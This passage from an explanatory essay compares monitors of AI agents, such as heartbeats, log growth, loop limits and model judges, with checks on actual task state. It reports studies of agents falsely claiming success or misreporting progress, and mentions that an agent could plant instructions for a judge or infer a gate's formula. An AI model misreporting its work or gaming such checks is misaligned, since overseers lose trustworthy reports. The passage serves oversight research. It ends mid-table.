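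Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as one in which at least one application that uses a system observes that the system is unhealthy, while the system's own observer observes that it is healthy. The same fault stops being gray as soon as the observer detects it. A memory leak is a typical example. It has no visible effect at first, then slows the applications down while the monitor still reads "healthy", and finally crashes the machine, which the monitor does detect.

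A wrong reading can also lead to a harmful repair. One of Azure's storage servers was almost out of capacity, but a bug in how it reported its resources hid this from the manager that assigned work. The manager kept sending it data to write, and the server crashed and rebooted. After the reboot it looked healthy, so the manager sent it more data. Eventually a detector took the server out of service because of the repeated reboots. That shifted its load to the remaining servers, more of them filled up, and the failure spread. Restarting the database agent would be just as pointless, though less destructive, because the database would reject the new agent's saves too.

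To catch such failures, Huang and colleagues recommend probes that imitate what applications do, such as sending data between servers and timing it. They acknowledge that a cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses the system, and that frequent probing adds load when the system may already be struggling. Some difference will therefore remain between what the monitors detect and what applications experience.

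The same gap can exist inside a single program. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 real failures from five mature systems in which part of a program stopped working while the process stayed alive. Their introductory case concerns ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate. Clients had been unable to write for more than ten minutes, but when the engineer on call sent ZooKeeper its standard status query, "RUOK", it returned the standard reply, "IMOK". Reading data also worked, but a test write would have exposed the failure immediately.

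Writing such tests by hand for every part of a large program is slow and error-prone, so Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen, a tool that analyses a program's code and generates watchdogs for it. The watchdogs run inside the program and repeat reduced versions of its risky operations, such as writing to a disk. Lou and colleagues report that in a trial on 22 real failures from six systems, the watchdogs detected 20, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and located the fault in 18. The watchdogs also exposed a previously unknown bug in the newest version of ZooKeeper.

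These watchdogs have very little independence, since they run inside the process they check. They worked well because they attempted the operation that mattered instead of checking whether the process was running. An external heartbeat is still necessary because if the whole process dies, the watchdogs stop too.

These sources don't establish how often failures get past a heartbeat. Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they offer this as first-hand experience. Lou and colleagues deliberately collected partial failures, so their 100 cases can't be used to estimate what share of all failures are partial. Wu, Pan and Huang (2024), in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, found 20 new bugs of this sort by injecting faults into the latest releases of six popular and heavily tested systems. Such bugs were therefore still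 there to be found, but a bug that appears under injected faults may be very rare in normal use. Accident reports are even less help with frequency. Public inquiries rarely examine cases where a dead-man's pedal stopped a train safely, so nobody can work out from them how reliable the pedal is.

### What monitors of agents read

Several monitors for current agents also rely on activity. *ProgressWatch* describes the one in Bernstein, a program that starts and supervises command-line coding agents. ProgressWatch is meant to distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that is just thinking. It checks the size and modification time of the session log on disk, not what the agent prints. If either has increased since the last check, it counts the agent as making progress. By default, it produces a stall event when the log has not changed for 120 seconds and returns a verdict to kill the process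 after 300 seconds. The supervising loop checks every 30 seconds.

The database agent finishes a step about every nine seconds, and each step adds lines to the log, so ProgressWatch would never flag it. ProgressWatch doesn't read the log's text, so even the false message "Good progress, most records corrected" counts as progress because it makes the file grow.

ProgressWatch could also report a healthy agent as stalled. If the agent starts a ten-minute test suite that writes nothing to the log until it ends, ProgressWatch reports a stall after about two minutes and recommends killing the agent after about five, halfway through the tests. An operator can raise both limits, but a real crash then takes longer to detect. So far, only the connection to Anthropic's Claude supports the log check. For the other agents, Bernstein detects only that the process has ended.

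Another common approach is to detect repetition by storing a hash, or short fingerprint, of each output. Two equal hashes in a row suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. This check is very fast and takes little compute, but changing one word changes the whole hash. If the database agent writes "corrected the postcode to match the city" and then "updated the postcode so that it matches the city", the detector treats these as two new outputs.

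Hashing the database's replies would probably work better than flagging agent outputs that are similar in wording or meaning. An agent that successfully repairs ten records may write ten messages that differ only in the record number, and these could easily be more alike than the stuck agent's reworded attempts. No similarity threshold would then separate the two agents correctly. Four hundred identical refusals from the database all produce the same hash, however the agent words its attempts. The hashes will differ if the database adds a time or request number to each refusal, unless the detector strips these out first.

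Some loops stop when the agent's edits become small, on the assumption that the work is nearly finished. That is often true, but small edits may also mean that the agent has run out of ideas and is making trivial changes. The most important edit can also be small. Adding the missing country code takes two letters per record and would make all ten records valid. An agent that alternates between two completely different drafts keeps making large edits, so this rule would never stop it.

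Step and token limits avoid the problem of interpretation because they stop the run after a fixed amount of activity. Macedo pairs such a limit with a detector for rounds without progress, which can end a run as stalled before it reaches the limit. The table shows how the monitors would respond to three failed runs and one healthy run. It assumes nine seconds per step, a heartbeat from a separate thread and a thirty-minute window for the stall rule on Φ.

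| Monitor | Crashed agent | Stuck, same text each time | Stuck, new wording each time | Healthy, silent for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | alarm within seconds | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Log growth, 120-second limit | alarm after two minutes | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
| Hash of the agent's output | no alarm | alarm within seconds | no alarm | no alarm |
| Size of edits | no alarm | alarm within seconds | alarm only if the changes are small | no alarm |
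| Limit of 500 steps | no alarm | stops after 75 minutes | stops after 75 minutes | no alarm |
| Stall rule on Φ | alarm after 30 minutes | alarm after 30 minutes | alarm after 30 minutes | no alarm |

Only the stall rule flags all three failures without also flagging the healthy run. But a heartbeat reveals a crash within seconds, and a hash reveals an exact repetition just as quickly, while the stall rule takes thirty minutes to notice either and its alarm doesn't show which of the two occurred. A five-minute window would make it faster, but it would then flag the healthy run too.

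### Loops without a limit

A step limit only helps if it applies to the loop that fails to stop. The popular frameworks for building agents, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, all provide limits on steps or turns. Hou and colleagues used their code-analysis tool, IAL-Scan (short for "infinite agentic loop"), to look for agents whose developers had left the limit out, made it ineffective or put it in the wrong place.

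IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common list of facts, such as loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, limits and exits. It does this because each framework expresses the same behaviour differently, and a loop may exist only in how the framework passes work between components. The tool then connects the facts into a graph and searches it for paths that return to their starting point. For each costly path, it checks whether a firm limit covers the whole path.

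In a project called bisheng, for example, the code queries a model in a loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools. Whenever the model requests a web search, the code appends the request and a reply to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The code contains a "break" command, but it exits only an inner loop. If the model kept requesting searches, the bill would keep growing, and each round would cost more than the last because it sends more text.

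IAL-Scan reported 74 unlimited loops in 6,549 repositories. Hou and colleagues reviewed them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The tool's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was therefore 91.9 percent, but this doesn't measure how many unlimited loops it missed. The 47 projects are about 0.7 percent of the repositories, which is best read as a minimum for the kinds of loop the tool can recognise.

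The figure also counts confirmed flaws in code, not failed runs. A loop with no effective limit may still have ended properly every time anyone ran it. Hou and colleagues exclude failures to make progress that depend on meaning and leave no trace in the structure of the code. The database agent's failure is of that kind, because whether its loop achieves anything depends on a rule inside the database. Measuring how often agents fail in that way would require choosing a set of runs before knowing how they ended, then checking the state of the task in each one.

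### Where activity monitors are worth having

Activity monitors are easy to set up because nobody has to define the goal. A company can use the same heartbeat for agents that repair records, answer customers or write code, but each agent needs its own Φ. For a one-off, ten-minute task, writing acceptance checks may be more trouble than the occasional failure would be.

These monitors also work well for the failures they were built for. Crashes are common and simple to remedy, and a missing heartbeat reveals one in seconds. The Waterfall pedal would probably have worked if the driver had been lighter or had fallen from his seat.

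Budget limits also work when nobody understands what has gone wrong. If a step costs three cents, a limit of 500 steps caps the bill at 15 dollars, however the agent has failed. But an agent can delete a customer table in its first step and stay well within its budget, so spending limits need to be paired with limits on what the agent has permission to change.

An operator can also use a simple alarm to decide when to run a more demanding check. When the log has had no new entries for two minutes, the supervising program could check whether a test suite is still running before it kills anything. When an agent has saved twenty times, the program could apply the validation rule to the live records. For the database agent, this check would run after about three minutes and return 0 of 10.

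## What agents report compared with the state of their tasks

The database agent wrote "Good progress, most records corrected" while the validation rule returned 0 of 10. To find out how often agents' reports are wrong in this way, researchers use tasks whose state can be read by software. They record what the agent claims, read the state separately, and compare the two over many runs. They also hide the correct answer from the agent, which could otherwise repeat it.

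Errors in these reports matter because a run often ends based on the agent's own output. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 popular agent frameworks, which they chose for variety rather than at random. In normal use, 13 of them stop or continue a run based on something the model produced, such as a closing message without a tool call.

### Reports in the middle of a task

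Wang and colleagues tested progress reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a phone that can't send picture messages. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. The four stages were gathering information, ready to act, under way (something has changed but the task isn't finished) and completed.

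To find the correct tag, software replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state. If the agent had changed nothing, the state didn't show whether it was still gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct.

Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four usually left the tag out, and the other seven included it in at least 93 percent of the messages that needed one. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for four generations of OpenAI models, oldest first.

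| Model | Before acting | Under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

The figures for the two newest models depend on a correction. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies in JSON, a data format, and GPT-6 Astra wrapped all of its own. The scoring software rejected wrapped tags, so Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper and scored the replies again. Before the correction, Astra scored zero at every stage. The tags inside its wrapper were often correct, but a program that relied on them would have received nothing usable.

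GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 often misreported their progress in the middle of tasks. When their tags were well-formed but wrong, they usually understated it. Among the five models that were weakest at this stage, 82 to 90 percent of such tags named a stage the task had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. An operator who read GPT-5.5's tags would often have seen "ready to act" after the agent had changed the customer's settings, and might have stopped an agent that was doing well. Reading more tags from the same run usually would not have helped, because in 67 percent of GPT-5.5's runs with at least two messages at this stage, all the tags on those messages were wrong.

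GPT-6 Astra's errors came at the end, where it named an earlier stage at 70 of 135 completed checkpoints. Eighteen of these came after it had correctly transferred the customer to a human, and 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. Whether these 60 are errors is debatable. The environment met the benchmark's conditions, but "completed" could also mean that the customer's problem is solved, and a transfer doesn't solve it. Wang and colleagues detected the confirmations by keyword and do not claim that caution caused the pattern. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate mid-task (94.7 and 74.1 percent) than at completion (about 64 percent each).

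For most operators, a late report of "completed" does less harm than a premature one. A late report wastes some time or prompts an unnecessary check, whereas a premature one can leave a customer without a working phone.

### Missing reports and wrong reports

Researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a test of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling or customer support. The script supplies the conversation up to a certain point, including the agent's earlier messages, and the model writes only the next turn.

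Suppose a user wants a meeting moved and the participants notified, and the script has just moved the meeting. The model should now send a message with the "under way" tag. It can fail by notifying the participants straight away instead of reporting, by leaving out the tag, by writing it in the wrong format, or by naming the wrong stage.

Six of the seven models in the main test reported correctly less often before completion than at completion, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. In most failures, the model called a tool or left out the tag. The models reported the wrong stage in at most 13.6 percent of responses at any checkpoint.

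Telling the model the true stage in the prompt barely narrowed the gap. A model told the stage doesn't need to judge it, so StageIF mainly measures whether models report when they should, and is weaker evidence about whether they know how far they have got. A reminder just before the response helped a little. At the two checkpoints where an action was available or pending, it cut omitted tags from 25.4 to 16.6 percent of responses, but models still made tool calls instead of reporting in about half of responses.

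An operator who receives no report can ask for one. Wang and colleagues asked three models 2,654 times, in a separate question, which stage of the task they were in, and the models answered correctly 98 percent of the time. However, the correct answer was always "gathering information", so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100 percent. Six models that had wrongly claimed completion repeated the claim when asked again, in all 820 follow-ups.

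A report can also change while the task stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested models at a point where one step was done and one remained. They removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. The second step was still undone, so "under way" remained the correct tag, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent of responses across nine models. In a follow-up with eight models, they varied the two changes separately, and each raised the rate.

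The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, which would have been true. But the instructions defined it as "the task is finished", and an operator would read it that way. The same misunderstanding could easily occur in a company whose agents hand work to one another. Under the causal condition for independence, the tag is a poor signal because it depends on something other than the state of the goal.

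### Ending a run on the agent's word

Wang and colleagues also tested how different stopping rules affect the work itself. Eight models each attempted 12 scripted tasks six times under each rule, and software checked the environment to determine whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Rule | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Stop when the tag says "completed" or is missing | 40.8 |
| Hand control to the user when a message contains no tool call | 53.8 |
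| Read the task's state and tell the agent to continue if it is unfinished | 40.8 |
| The same, with permission to use default values for missing details | 81.1 |

Under the tag rule, 22.7 percent of runs ended because of a missing tag, and 1.6 percent ended because of a false "completed". Asking the agent again for the missing tag would probably have let some of those runs continue.

The last two rows show that reading the state wasn't enough by itself. Many agents were waiting for a detail that the scripted user would never supply, and telling them the task was unfinished didn't provide it. The user's messages in the first two rows included permission to use default values, so it is fairer to compare those rows with the last one. Even then, the state rule prompted the agent differently and the tag rule added reporting instructions, so the differences don't come from the stopping rules alone.

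A replay of 336 recorded runs avoids this problem because it only determines where each rule would have stopped the same run. The tag rule would have ended 114 runs correctly, while a rule based on the task's state would have ended 164 correctly.

### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents' closing messages rather than their reports along the way. It covers 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models or model families. A run counted as failed if the final state of the environment didn't match the task's specification. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by phrases in the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" as false success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failure.

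| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs. The 616 false successes make up about 6 percent of all runs. If every successful run claimed success, about 7 percent of all success claims were false.

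A human reader agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels in a sample of 200. However, sorting by phrases may count some true statements about part of a task as false successes. For example, an agent that cancels a booking but forgets the refund may truthfully write that the booking "has been cancelled".

The telecom figure is the most interesting for the independence claim because the simulated customer can also check the phone and may contradict a false claim. Advani suggests that this kind of verification may suppress false success, but does not claim to have shown it. Telecom was the only domain with such a check. It had 15 false successes and differs from the other two domains in many ways.

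False success also varied widely by model, making up 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures and 79 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers. In the failures Advani inspected, it tended to argue in its reasoning that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found an even higher rate in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Ma and colleagues used for training. Agents recorded a verdict on their own work in 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8 percent of those runs the verdict was success. These agents used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current ones.

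### Detecting false success from the record

If the final message can't be trusted, another model could read the whole run and judge it. Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured them by AUROC. This is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

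No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification and the list of expected actions. The judges tended to rate runs with phrases of completion as more successful than runs with phrases of failure, whatever had happened. All five judges are now old, so 0.65 isn't a ceiling for model judges in general.

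Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in runs whose true outcome was known. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that were absent from its training. Part of this could be circular, because Advani used phrases in the closing message to select the false successes. But a version given everything except the closing message did almost as well as one given only that message (0.924 and 0.934, probably on an easier test with familiar tasks). The rest of the record, including the tool calls and their results, therefore contains information about the outcome, which fits the earlier argument that a log can support a good guess about progress.

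Advani's AppWorld test contains only failed runs, and its scores measure how well each method separates runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from runs in which it honestly reported failure. A classifier that saw only the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95, and the best judge scored 0.54. A perfect judge of task completion would rate every run as failed and score 0.5, so the judges' low scores are no evidence that they missed failures. The classifier's 0.95 means that it can predict which failed agents will claim success, but an operator can learn this by reading the claim.

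Advani also reports that the τ²-bench classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged 10 percent of runs, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the judge 13 percent. But these percentages come from different mixtures of runs:

- Of every 100 runs, the classifier flagged 10, and half of those were false successes. Those 5 were 72 percent of the total, so the total was about 7.
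- The judge also flagged 10 of every 100, and 58 percent of those were false successes. Those 5.8 were 13 percent of the total, so the total was about 45.

When 45 of every 100 runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10 runs can catch at most 22 percent of them, even if every flag is correct. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier still scored 0.83 to the judge's 0.64 on the judge's own test set. The classifier is better, but the ratio of four to eight overstates its advantage.

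The classifier also needs true outcomes from the setting where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. A simpler linear version recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 examples of each outcome from the new domain. False successes made up about a tenth of the airline and retail runs, so a company with similar rates would have to check whether the goal was met in about a thousand runs to find 100 of them. After that, it could monitor many more runs from their logs with little extra effort.

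### Agents that test their own work

An agent can improve its report by checking the environment first. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well such checks work for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Language models read each recorded run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. Software then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official evaluator to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

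The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53 percent of cases. On average, these checks found an error in 61.43 percent of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25 percent of the correct ones. Of the solutions that passed, only 51.52 percent were correct. These averages correspond roughly to the following breakdown of 100 first solutions.

| First solution | Check finds an error | Check finds no error |
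|---|---|---|
| Wrong (69) | 42 | 27 |
| Correct (31) | 3 | 28 |

A pass raises the chance that the solution is correct from 31 to about 51 percent. A reported error is much stronger evidence, because about 93 percent of the solutions with one are wrong.

The 51.52 percent figure applies to first solutions rather than final answers. Luo and colleagues found that agents repaired about half of the errors they detected. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the end of the run. These figures depend on where in the run the language models located the first complete solution. If they chose a point too early, an unfinished draft would count as a wrong solution and ordinary work would count as a repair.

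Training can improve this behaviour. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model work until it reached a complete solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair the solution. They trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. The task completion rates of the three models trained this way rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Two also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs unlike the training tasks, and the third lost about 2 points.

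### Knowing when to stop

An agent may also reach the goal without recognising that it has. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, such as switching on a lamp, in simulated houses. The agent sees the house through a camera at its own position and gets no feedback on whether an action worked. It has to end each run with a report, which software compares with the hidden state of the house.

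VIGIL scores the final state of the house separately from the agent's report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both ended about 40 percent of runs with the house in the right state. Doubao also reported this correctly in 37.1 percent of runs, but InternVL did so in only 17.4 percent, often because it kept going until it ran out of steps. Other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, more often submitted reports that didn't match the state of the house.

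When Chen and colleagues told the agents whether their actions had worked, the agents completed more tasks, but reports improved only for agents whose reports had already tended to match the state of the house. If software can read that state, it can end the run as soon as the lamp is on, which prevents InternVL's error without improving the model, though a robot in a real house may have no such software.

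*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a similar design for 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The agent writes code to move the robot and calls a function named "done" when it considers the task finished. A hidden checker determines whether the agent succeeded, and the agent never sees the result. The design can reveal both overclaiming, where the agent declares a failed task complete, and underclaiming, where it succeeds but doesn't recognise it.

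Nine combinations of model and surrounding software succeeded in 184 of 675 attempts overall. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 73.3 percent, and the weakest combination had 2.7 percent. Lyu and colleagues write that the agents' difficulties included aligning objects, keeping hold of them, and judging whether a task was complete. In some failed attempts the robot successfully carried out motions the agent ordered, which confirmed where the arm went but not what happened to the object.

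A fair comparison of overclaiming has to look only at failed attempts. If every agent reported "done" after every attempt, the weakest combination's claims would be right 2.7 percent of the time and Astra's 73.3 percent, although neither would have judged whether it had succeeded.

Agents can also stop too early when a task has several outputs. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on tasks spread over phones, computers and smart-home devices. The best agent completed 12.5 percent of the tasks. About 28.7 percent of the failed runs met at least one of the task's conditions, and some agents stopped before all the conditions were met. An agent that has just saved the right file may report that step accurately but be wrong about whether the whole task is complete.

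### What has improved, and where the benchmarks stop

Newer models are clearly less likely to name a stage the task has already left. In the telecom tasks of Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra never did this in 726 mid-task messages. Claude Opus 5 was right in 94.7 percent of such messages, compared with about 16 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The models ran with different reasoning settings and sometimes with different simulated customers, so the improvement may not come from the newer models alone.

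It is less clear whether false success has become rarer. Astra claimed completion at at most one of 956 checkpoints where the telecom task was unfinished. But telecom is the domain where Advani found few false successes among older models, so a similar result for airline and retail tasks would be more convincing.

All these studies needed tasks whose state software can check, and an operator can often check the state of such tasks too. People depend most on an agent's report when no such check exists, as with a market analysis. Benchmarks with known answers can't show how accurate reports are on that kind of work.

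Even if an agent judges its solutions equally well in a new setting, its reports may not be equally reliable there, because their reliability also depends on how hard the work is. Suppose an agent's checks pass 90 percent of correct solutions and 39 percent of wrong ones, as in the terminal tasks. At a company where 80 percent of its first solutions are correct, about 90 percent of those that pass will be correct. At a company with harder work, where only 10 percent are correct, only about 20 percent of those that pass will be correct.

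## Experiments that change who judges progress

Comparing an agent's reports with the state of its task shows how often the reports are wrong, but not whether the work would turn out better if someone else decided what counts as progress. Testing this requires changing the judge while keeping the agent and the task the same, then comparing the results. Park and Choi did this with their sign-up website, whose visitors exist only in a simulator that the agent cannot reach.

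### Three gates for one agent

The agent's task was to get as many simulated visitors as possible to sign up. In each cycle it edited the site, and a gate accepted or rejected the edit. Accepted edits went live. After a rejection, the site reverted to its last accepted version, and the agent read the gate's reasons before trying again. Each of the three gates had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

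- The self-report gate accepted any edit if the agent had changed files and explained why the change would help.
- The judge gate used a separate, stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the full text of the site's files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of attractive additions that make a page heavier.
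- The outside gate accepted an edit only if the simulator's count of sign-ups rose.

In every run, a monitor that didn't affect the verdicts also recorded the simulator's sign-up count, so Park and Choi could compare each verdict with the goal-delta. The simulator uses a few properties of the site to calculate a probability of signing up, then applies it to the same group of simulated visitors throughout a run. Two identical versions of the site therefore get the same count, and a rise or fall can't be due to luck.

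The isolation described earlier passed its test before every run, but an agent could still find ways around it. The simulator reads files that the agent wrote, and one of those files could in principle be a link to something else. The judge reads them too, so an agent could hide instructions to the judge in the site's text, although Park and Choi saw no sign of this. The outside gate gave the agent the new count after each cycle, and over a very long run an agent might work out the simulator's formula from these numbers.

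### What each gate let through

The edit counts in this table follow from the rates Park and Choi report. The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3.

| | Self-report gate | Judge gate | Outside gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that did not raise sign-ups | 10 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| How many of these the gate accepted | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Edits that raised sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
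| How many of these the gate accepted | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Highest sign-ups reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final sign-ups | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so the self-report gate accepted every edit, including the 30 (56 percent) that brought no improvement.

The judge was stricter, but not much more accurate. Of the nine edits it accepted, four (44 percent) lowered sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight real gains (37.5 percent). Real gains made up 56 percent of the edits it accepted, compared with 44 percent of all eighteen. Picking nine edits at random would include at least five of the eight real gains about 32 percent of the time, so with this few edits, the results don't show whether the judge was better than chance.

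The judge's reasons sounded sensible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the change looked clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It also accepted a short line about other satisfied users, which reduced sign-ups by 10. It rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, though they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

One run under the self-report gate shows how the losses built up.

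| Cycle | What the agent did | Sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps that came before signing up | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page around benefits, with a clear button | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added a line about other users above the button | 98 |
| 5 | Added an email field to the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | 91 |

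All six edits follow ordinary advice for such a site (though a company might not want the extra sign-ups from cycle 3). The first three sounded good and worked, because they fixed obvious faults. The next three also sounded good, but each one reduced sign-ups. The agent recorded all six as improvements. A stall rule with a window of three cycles would have raised an alarm at the end of cycle 6, because sign-ups had not exceeded their cycle 3 peak. The outside gate would have rejected the edit in cycle 4 and kept the site at 104 sign-ups, and the agent might then have tried something else.

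### Keeping gains without better ideas

Ten of eighteen edits failed under each gate, so the outside gate didn't visibly improve the agent's proposals. Park and Choi write that the agent proposed fewer bad edits under this gate, but their results give a failure rate of 56 percent for all three gates. A site that already does well is harder to improve, so the same failure rate on a better-performing site might hide a small improvement in the proposals, but the experiment is too small to tell.

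Runs with the outside gate finished with an average of 36.3 more sign-ups than runs with the self-report gate. About half of that gap, 18.3 sign-ups, is what the self-report runs lost after their peaks. The rest is the difference between the peaks. The outside gate may also have contributed to that difference, because each new gain was added to the best version of the site so far instead of a damaged one.

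In an early version of the setup, rejected edits stayed live, and final sign-ups did not differ clearly between the gates. Correct verdicts apparently helped only when they determined which edits stayed on the site. An operator who only displays the goal measure on a dashboard may therefore benefit much less than these results suggest, unless someone acts on it.

Park and Choi also tested whether seeing the simulator's numbers helped the agent. In three further runs, the outside gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected". These runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 sign-ups, an average of 110, compared with 130, 117 and 92 in the runs with full feedback. Half of the edits failed, close to the usual 56 percent. A modest benefit from the numbers could easily go unnoticed in six runs, but most of the gate's value came from the verdict alone. Withholding the numbers also makes it harder for an agent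 to reconstruct the formula behind the count.

### A goal that the files reveal

To test whether the setup favours the outside gate whatever the task, Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a goal that anyone could check by reading the files. The site had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, have exactly three steps, and use 40 to 80 words of text. Φ was the number of these five requirements that the site met, and all the gates had the same list.

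The judge now accepted every edit that met another requirement and rejected every edit that did not. The self-report gate still accepted every edit, and half of them were useless because the agent kept polishing the text after the site had met all five requirements. These useless edits did no harm, unlike the losses in the main task, so the error rates in the two tasks don't measure quite the same kind of failure. In an earlier version of this test, 17 percent of the edits the judge accepted were useless. That error disappeared once Park and Choi stopped cutting off the files the judge read and also showed it the exact changes and its earlier verdicts.

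The control task strongly supports the goal claim. In the main task, the judge could have worked out the page's size and text length from the files, but it had no information about how much each affected sign-ups. In the control task, it had the exact definition of the goal and did not need the simulator. With the simulator's formula, the judge could presumably have calculated the right verdicts in the main task too.

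The experiment gives less support to the independence claim, because it has no condition in which the agent reads the simulator's count itself and decides which of its edits to keep. Such an agent might also have reached 113. Under the self-report gate, the agent was never asked to measure anything. It had to produce an edit in every cycle and explain why the edit would raise sign-ups, so it had little occasion to write that it wouldn't. Asking the agent for a probability might have brought out some useful doubt.

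### How far to trust the result

The experiment is a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and one main task. Three runs per gate are too few to show how much the gates differ. The worst run under the outside gate with full feedback ended at 92, close to the self-report run in the table, which ended at 91.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. They registered their hypotheses in advance, though they did not complete the step that would have frozen them. The registered definition counted an error only when a gate accepted an edit that left sign-ups exactly the same. None of the three gates made an error by that definition, because every bad edit accepted in the main task had lowered sign-ups. Park and Choi then widened the definition to include losses and disclosed the change. The new definition is clearly better, since a loss is worse than no change, but the headline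 comparison depends on it.

The outside gate's error rate is zero by definition, because the gate accepts an edit only when the count rises, and an error is an accepted edit for which the same count did not rise. An error rate of zero can also mean that the test was too narrow. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested automatic completion gates with deliberately damaged work and found no false acceptances, but the gates then accepted a second kind of damage in 14 of 60 cases. For three releases, one gate had passed a data processing agreement with all its headings and no text beneath them. The first tests missed this because they removed the headings along with the text. For the sign-up site, the equivalent of a second test would be to use real visitors.

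Real visitors would also be less predictable. Suppose 1,000 new people see each version of a site and about 10 percent of them sign up. An edit that truly adds six sign-ups per thousand visitors would show a rise about 67 percent of the time, and an edit that loses six would show one about 33 percent of the time. For edits of that size, a gate that accepts any rise would hardly be better than the judge, which accepted 63 percent of good edits and 40 percent of bad ones. With 10,000 visitors per version, the gate would accept about 92 percent of the good edits and 8 percent of the bad ones, but the operator would have to wait longer for each result.

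How often the agent was wrong depends on the simulator's formula. If the formula had rewarded testimonials, fewer edits would have failed. Park and Choi accept this and claim only the direction of the effect. They point out that, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible had no effect or did harm in large experiments on real websites. That makes their 56 percent figure believable, but it doesn't validate the formula.

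### A judge that can run its own checks

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks on coding agents. In four of them, a second model acted as a critic that could run the work as well as read it, whereas the judge of the sign-up site could only read. The critic starts with the task but not the agent's conversation, and it can run its own tests in the agent's workspace. It isn't allowed to change the work, and it sends its findings back to the agent for repair.

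Each design was tested with seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without any of the designs, the models solved an average of 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each design, the table gives the change in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the design.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
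|---|---|---|---|---|
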